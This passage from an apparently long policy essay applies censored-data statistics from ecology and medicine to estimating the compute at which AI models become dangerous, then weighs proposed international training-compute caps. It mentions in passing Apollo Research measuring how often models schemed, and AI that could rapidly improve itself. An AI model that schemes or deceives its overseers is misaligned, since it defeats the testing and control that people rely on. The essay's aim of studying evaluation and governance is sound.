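The method assumes that a site's status doesn't change between visits. This can fail for animals, which wander in and out of a study area, but it holds for a finished AI model as long as everyone tests the same version. The method's other assumptions, such as that the teams' detections are independent, are harder to meet. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same models. In the extreme case, both would find the capability in the same ten models, and the analyst would conclude that s = 1 and F = 0.5.

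The capability may also be easier to detect in some capable models than in others. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* reports a related problem with birds, where the chance of detecting each one depends strongly on its position relative to the observer. Suppose testers find the capability 90% of the time in half of the capable models and 50% of the time in the other half. Two teams would agree more often than the standard model predicts, and an analyst using that model would estimate F at about 0.66 instead of the true 0.71.

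A line of AI models may gain or lose a capability from one model to the next, much as a site that ecologists survey over many years may gain or lose a species. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, extended the method to sites that change between survey periods, with repeat visits in each period. *Shifting Heights?*, a study that returned to marmot sites in the Alps after 40 years, notes that this requires at least two surveys per period. For AI, each model would be a period, so at least two teams would have to test it independently. The analyst could rule out losses if more compute never removes a capability within a line.

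That assumption also supplies positive controls, because once one model in a line is confirmed to have the capability, every larger model in that line must have it too. But developers have little reason to keep running the same evaluation after they have put safeguards in place.

Even estimating s directly from controls can leave F uncertain. With seven successes on ten controls, the 95% interval for s runs from 0.35 to 0.93, and F(25.0) in the invented data could range from about 0.4 to 1. With 70 successes on 100 controls, the interval for s narrows to 0.60 to 0.79, and the range for F(25.0) to 0.53 to 0.83. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 known positives for a useful estimate of sensitivity. That paper studied software that searches test transcripts for flaws, and examples of such flaws are much easier to collect than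 models with a dangerous capability.

### Assuming a shape for the distribution

A parametric model assumes that T follows a particular distribution, such as the lognormal, and estimates only its median and spread. It can also include covariates, which are other facts about each line. Korley describes a standard form, the accelerated failure time model. With release date as the covariate, it becomes

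log₁₀ T = μ − t × log₁₀ g + σ × ε

Here μ is the typical threshold at a reference date, t is the number of years since then, g is the yearly factor by which the required compute falls, and σ is the spread between lines. In the lognormal model, the random term ε is standard normal. The model's smooth curve gives a value for any percentile at any date.

A lognormal fit to the invented data, with s = 1 and no date effect, has a median of 25.6 and a standard deviation of 0.83 orders of magnitude. The median is close to Turnbull's, but the 5th percentile is 24.2, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the data include no tests of a model that small. This percentile comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, and a shape with a thinner lower tail would give a higher value. In Korley's simulations, a model with the wrong distribution deviated from the truth mainly in the tails.

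With s = 0.7, the lognormal fit fails because the likelihood keeps rising as the spread shrinks towards zero. The best fit puts every line's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and treats all the negatives at larger scales as misses, so the 5th percentile equals the median. Software might report this as a very precise result, but five lines are too few to estimate a spread when the testers can miss the capability.

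A release-date effect would add a third unknown. The analyst could instead take g from research on general capabilities, where every model has a score, so no results are censored. Ho and colleagues first estimated how capability rises with compute within model families that share a training recipe. They then assumed the same slope for all models and measured how much capability at a given level of compute improved over time.

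Mertens and colleagues provide further evidence that one value of g may not suit every scale. They ran separate regressions for major developers' models below and above the median training compute. Benchmark scores, on a logit scale, rose less than half as steeply with compute in the upper group as in the lower. In the upper group, but not the lower, models released from late 2023 onwards did clearly better for their compute than earlier ones. An estimate of g from small models could therefore be misleading for frontier models.

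### Capabilities that scaling alone may never produce

In a standard model, every line eventually reaches the threshold if it keeps growing. That may be false for a capability that depends on data a developer never collects or on a physical skill that text cannot convey. Medical researchers face the same question when a treatment cures some patients, who will never relapse however long doctors follow them.

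Pal and Barui (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Inference for Semi-Parametric Transformation Cure Models with Interval Censored Data*, study models that allow for this. In the simplest, a fraction π of patients are cured, and the rest relapse at times that follow an ordinary distribution. For lines of AI models, this becomes

F(C) = (1 − π) × H(C)

where π is the share of lines that scaling alone would never make dangerous, and H is the distribution of T among the others. A second version, the promotion-time model, assumes that each patient has a random number of hidden causes of relapse and is cured if that number is zero. If the average number is φ, the cured fraction is e^(−φ).

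Researchers look for a plateau, where the share of patients who relapse levels off well below 100% despite long follow-up. In AI results, missed detections can also produce a plateau. As compute grows, the reported share of positives approaches s × (1 − π), so researchers can estimate only this product from the plateau's height, not s or π separately.

The invented data can't support an estimate of π. With s = 1, a third of the probability lies above 26.0, and any π from zero to 1/3 fits equally well. With s = 0.7, the top of that range falls to about 5%. Pal and Barui note that earlier researchers, with far more than five observations, had trouble estimating all the parameters of their more general model at once because the estimates were unstable and had large standard errors. A credible estimate of π would need many lines with models well beyond the scale at which others became dangerous,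 and a good measurement of s.

### Putting a prior on the sensitivity

A Bayesian analysis treats s as uncertain instead of fixing it. The analyst combines a prior distribution, perhaps based on positive controls, with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution for s and F. This posterior gives the probability that T is below any given level. Klausch and colleagues' colonoscopy model, described earlier, uses this approach for tests that miss cases.

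Uncertainty about s, the chance that one attempt detects a capability the model has, makes a run of negatives less convincing. Suppose five independent attempts to find a capability all fail. If s is known to be 0.7, a capable model would go undetected 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If the analyst's prior for s is instead a beta distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the chance of five misses rises to 1.05%, because s may be well below 0.7. An analyst who began with even odds would then put the probability that the model is capable at about 1% instead of 0.24%.

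With a handful of lines, the posterior for s will look much like the prior. In the invented data, the likelihoods vary by a factor of less than two between s = 0.3 and s = 1. Analysts who disagree about the testers' skill will still disagree after seeing the results, and their estimates of F will differ as a result. A prior on the spread σ can stop the lognormal fit from collapsing, but the low percentiles will then depend heavily on that prior as well. An analyst should therefore publish results under several priors, including a pessimistic one for s.

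### Reporting a range instead of a point

The economist Charles Manski developed an alternative called partial identification. The analyst makes only assumptions that are easy to defend and reports every value of F consistent with them and the data. In the simplest version, the analyst asks how many of the six invented lines have the capability at each scale.

| Training compute (log₁₀ FLOP) | Lines with the capability if all negatives are right | Lines with the capability if negatives count for nothing |
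|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 25.0 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| 25.5 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |
| 26.0 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |

If all the negatives are correct, the median threshold of these six lines lies between 24.5 and 26.0. If the analyst trusts only the positives, the median is at most 26.0 and has no lower limit. At every scale, the bottom of the range is the same in both columns because it depends only on positives. *When Is a Species Declining?*, a study of reptile surveys, likewise treats the share of sites where observers saw a species as a lower bound on the share where it lives. After six rounds of surveys, that bound was very close to the estimated share.

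Analysts can narrow the range for F, the share of lines that have the capability at a given scale, by assuming a minimum for the sensitivity s. If half of the lines test positive and s is at least 0.6, F lies between 0.5 and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. With no assumed minimum for s, the upper limit is 1.

The data can sometimes bound the error rates too. *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation* uses death certificates for cancer patients over 85. According to the certificates, 9% had died of cancer and 74% of other causes within ten years of diagnosis. If doctors recorded the wrong cause for 5% of the deaths in each group, the true figure for cancer was 5.4%. They can't have recorded more than 10.84% of the other deaths as cancer, because that alone would produce more cancer deaths than the certificates show. Similarly, if only 3% of AI models at some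 scale test positive, the false-positive rate at that scale can't be much above 3%, apart from sampling error.

Partial identification still works with few lines, and it shows how much a narrower estimate depends on assumptions. But the ranges in the table describe only these six lines. Applying them to future lines requires a further allowance for chance and assumes that those lines will be similar. The ranges may also be too wide to settle a decision, in which case the analyst has to openly defend a stronger assumption about s.

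### Fits to real evaluation data

No one appears to have published a fit of any of these models to real dangerous-capability results on the compute scale. Researchers have used methods for censored data to answer other questions about language models. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many responses a model will generate before the first unsafe one, when testers stop after a limited number. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) estimates how many tokens a model uses before it finishes a problem correctly or incorrectly. In both cases, researchers can generate as many observations as their budget allows, whereas a new line of frontier models takes a developer years to build.

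Bova and colleagues came closest with their model of how testing falls behind capability, which borrows from the same branch of statistics. They didn't fit it to real evaluations because they couldn't turn the reported results into detection rates. In one of their examples, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported the percentage of responses in which models schemed. In the other, METR reported average pass rates and partial progress on hard tasks from its tests of software skills. Neither kind of figure shows how often the testers would have missed an ability that the model had.

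An analyst trying to fit one of these models now would lack measured sensitivities and many of the training compute figures. Independent repeat tests would give an estimate of s even without controls, if the teams reported each model's result separately.

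## What the bounds imply for the level of an international cap

Proposed caps on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The survey also lists a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which mentions that figure as an initial ceiling that regulators often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes another treaty, by Tolga Bilge, with a ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

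| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Lighter rules above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ (only in a joint international laboratory) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |

*How to Catch a GPU* gives the numbers without the evidence behind them. Existing regulation offers little help because its thresholds are based on the size of current models, so they identify the most advanced models, which may or may not be dangerous. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ covered the frontier models of the time, while the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order was probably above every existing model.

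### The case for 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in their draft agreement of November 2025. They use the performance of the best existing models to judge what scale of training appears safe with algorithms from mid-2025. The cap is slightly below the compute of three models they name: DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

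Scher and colleagues expect the threshold compute T to be higher because models of that size had not turned out to be dangerous. This is reasoning from negative results, and nobody has measured how likely experience with those models was to reveal a danger.

How much this matters depends on the capability. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. We don't need a sensitive test to see that DeepSeek-V3 can't do that. But Scher and colleagues also want to stop short of systems that could automate AI research, and a cap meant to prevent biological weapons would have to exclude models that merely help an amateur make them. Negative results for these capabilities are much easier to get wrong.

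The named models exceed the cap by a factor of 3 to 5 (0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude). Scher and colleagues call this margin "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress". They count 50 to 100 models that already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, so the largest apparently harmless model exceeded the cap by a larger factor.

The proposed treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so the buffer mainly has to cover progress made before the treaty takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year over the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, a run at the cap would now produce abilities that took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. At a tenfold yearly rate, the figure is about 2 × 10²⁵. The slower rate would nearly use up the buffer relative to the three named models, and the faster rate would exhaust it.

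The draft therefore includes a way to change the cap. Developers would report every run above 10²² FLOP to a technical body before starting it. The body could test the resulting models and halt a class of runs if it saw worrying capabilities. Its director-general could change the cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block a permanent reduction even if new evidence showed the cap was too high.

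### What each kind of result can show about a cap

A cap is too high if even one model trained with less compute than it allows is confirmed to have a dangerous capability. For example, if OpenAI trained Astra with less than 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap at that level would not have prevented the model's critical hacking capabilities.

Positive evaluations can't show that a cap is low enough. Suppose the smallest model with a confirmed capability took 10²⁶ FLOP, and negotiators propose a cap of 10²⁵. T could still be anywhere up to 10²⁶, including below the proposed cap. The absence of positives at smaller scales is reassuring only if someone has tested models there and would probably have found the capability if it were there.

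Let F(C) be the probability, before testing, that T for a given line is at or below a proposed cap C. If testers evaluate a model trained at C with sensitivity s and find nothing, the probability becomes

F(C) × (1 − s) / [F(C) × (1 − s) + 1 − F(C)]

If F(C) starts at 20%, a negative result lowers it to 15% when the evaluation's sensitivity s is 0.3, to 7% when s is 0.7 and to 2.4% when s is 0.9. A decision-maker who wants F(C) below 5% after a negative result needs a sensitivity of at least 0.79. To demonstrate that sensitivity with 95% confidence, the testers would have to find the capability in 13 out of 13 independent positive controls.

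### Choosing a percentile

If the cap is above T, developers may legally train a dangerous model. If it is far below T, they have to give up models that would have been useful and harmless.

Barnett thinks training a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters as well. Governments can raise a cap that proves too low, although they can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

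Suppose each order of magnitude by which the cap exceeds T costs a, and each order by which it falls short costs b. Raising the cap slightly increases the loss at rate a if T is already at or below the cap, and reduces it at rate b otherwise. The expected loss is lowest where these effects balance:

a × F(C) = b × [1 − F(C)], so F(C) = 1/(1 + R)

Here R = a/b is the loss ratio. If setting the cap too high is as bad as setting it too low, R is 1 and the best cap is the median of T. If it is 19 times as bad, the best cap is the 5th percentile.

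The invented distribution from the earlier examples has a median of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Its 5th percentile is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 0.82 orders of magnitude below the median. A cap at the median would be almost seven times higher than one at the 5th percentile and would have an even chance of permitting a dangerous model.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chance that T is at or below the cap | Loss ratio at which this cap is best |
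|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.13% | 740 |
| 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 99 |
| 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 19 |
| 10²⁵ | 16% | 5.3 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 1 |
| 10²⁷ | 99.9% | 1/740 |

Scher and colleagues write of the "massive negative effect" of setting a cap too high but don't state a ratio. Kaur's illustrative regulator, with a ratio of 100, would choose roughly the 1st percentile. Under this distribution, nobody worried about dangerous AI would choose 10²⁷. People who propose that cap presumably believe T is much higher.

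Greater uncertainty about T lowers the best cap even if the median stays the same. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of half an order, the 5th percentile falls to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and a loss ratio of only 14 justifies a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the rule above, a cap two orders of magnitude too high is twice as bad as a cap one order too high. If permitting any dangerous model is a catastrophe, the size of the excess may hardly matter. Suppose instead that the loss is 19 whenever the cap is at or above T, and 1 for each order of magnitude by which the cap is below T. With the original distribution, the best cap is then 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about the 1st percentile instead of the 5th.

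A treaty also covers many lines, and one dangerous model may be enough to cause the harm. If ten lines have independent thresholds drawn from this distribution, a cap at the 5th percentile has a 40% chance of being too high for at least one of them. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a cap of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Who has to prove what

Negotiators may not agree on a distribution or a loss ratio, in which case the cap will depend on who has the burden of proof. Line 1 in the invented data has a negative result at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a positive one at 3.2 × 10²⁵. If developers have to prove that training is safe, the cap belongs at the lower figure, as long as the negative result is trustworthy. If regulators have to prove that it is dangerous, the cap can be just below the higher figure.

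Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil that would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Barnett also recommends a conservative approach, because governments may be unable to recognise the point of no return before they pass it. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar request in a post of 30 November, which urged laboratories to prove their safeguards work before they cross each new capability threshold.

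The obvious objection is that this standard may be impossible for any developer to meet. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to show how a system reaches its conclusions, but they concede that this isn't possible in practice. If negative results never count, no amount of testing can support a higher cap, and someone sufficiently worried could use the same argument for a cap of 10²⁴, 10²² or 10²⁰ FLOP. A low cap would also have real drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

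Supporters of a low cap can reply that they accept some negative results. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unsupervised because models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and they would let people keep using existing models. Their draft allows exemptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Years of public use can be a more sensitive test than a few weeks in a laboratory, since many people try a model with tools its developer never considered, although secret misuse may go unnoticed. A wide margin is easier to defend if its supporters say in advance how sensitive evaluations would have to be for them to narrow it.

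Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Like Ho and Berg, he finds a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test more informative than a pass. He therefore recommends tests whose positive results would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help.

A test demanding enough to convince everyone can easily miss a real danger, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues might have done. A government that waited for such a trial to find a danger could leave its cap too high for years, and would get that proof only after someone had trained the dangerous model.

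### Compute as a trigger for testing

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" to select models for evaluation and risk assessment. Those results, rather than compute alone, would determine the safeguards a developer must adopt. The AI Act is similar in that a developer whose model crosses its threshold may present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk. An error in the threshold does less harm under this approach, because a harmless model above it faces extra testing instead of a ban.

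Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty on this pattern. Models above a compute threshold would undergo audits during development, and public AI safety institutes would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. If the institutes found it unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

However, the audits would depend on the same evaluations whose negative results are hard to trust. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit partly because evaluations can't detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A limit also applies before training, while an audit needs a model to examine. Auditing at intervals during training partly solves this timing problem, because testers can examine the model before it reaches its full ability. But the model may still become dangerous before anyone stops the run if it improves quickly between audits or the testers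 miss a capability.

Other proposals would restrict how companies use their compute, or the risk they create, rather than the size of a training run. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for instance to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. They admit that such judgements are subjective and would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a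 year. They think this would most likely not be enough on its own, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

### Changing the cap as evidence arrives

Under most proposals, the threshold would change over time. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review it at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues propose a full review conference every three years, with faster technical changes in between.

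Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using broad capability tests to keep the threshold up to date. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, an expert panel would lower the limit. If the model needed a third of the compute, for example, a proportional change would lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Every model gets a score on such tests, so the panel would not have to wait for a dangerous capability to appear. The proposal also includes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A broad score can also miss a change in one specific ability, such as virology.

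New evidence can also justify a higher cap. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as researchers learn which models are harmless, and they note that society may become better at defending itself. According to Faisal, OpenAI thinks that limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. But Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements in what developers can get out of a trained model. A government that raises its cap to match the latest negative result would have no such buffer.

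If a model trained with compute at or below the cap is confirmed to have the dangerous capability, the cap should be lowered immediately to below that model's compute, by enough to allow for T being lower still. A negative result for a model above the cap supports raising the cap only if the testers know how sensitive their tests are and have corrected for later improvements in training.

A cap also limits new evidence, because nobody may train larger models to test. Regulators could retest the larger models that already exist whenever elicitation improves. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft would track such improvements, since a new way of prompting could make an old model much more capable. Heim and Koessler mention thresholds that move automatically with the largest existing model, but this would not work for a cap, because the cap itself determines how large new models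 may be.

Repeated reductions eventually make a cap hard to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably find an unconcealed facility with about 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The cooling equipment of a facility with 1,000 looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. At 40% of their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a violator could exceed Scher and colleagues' cap in a building that satellites might miss. A higher cap would not make that hidden run less dangerous, but it would allow larger runs in the open. Barnett expects limits on compute to become infeasible if training methods improve until a single consumer graphics card can produce a dangerous model.
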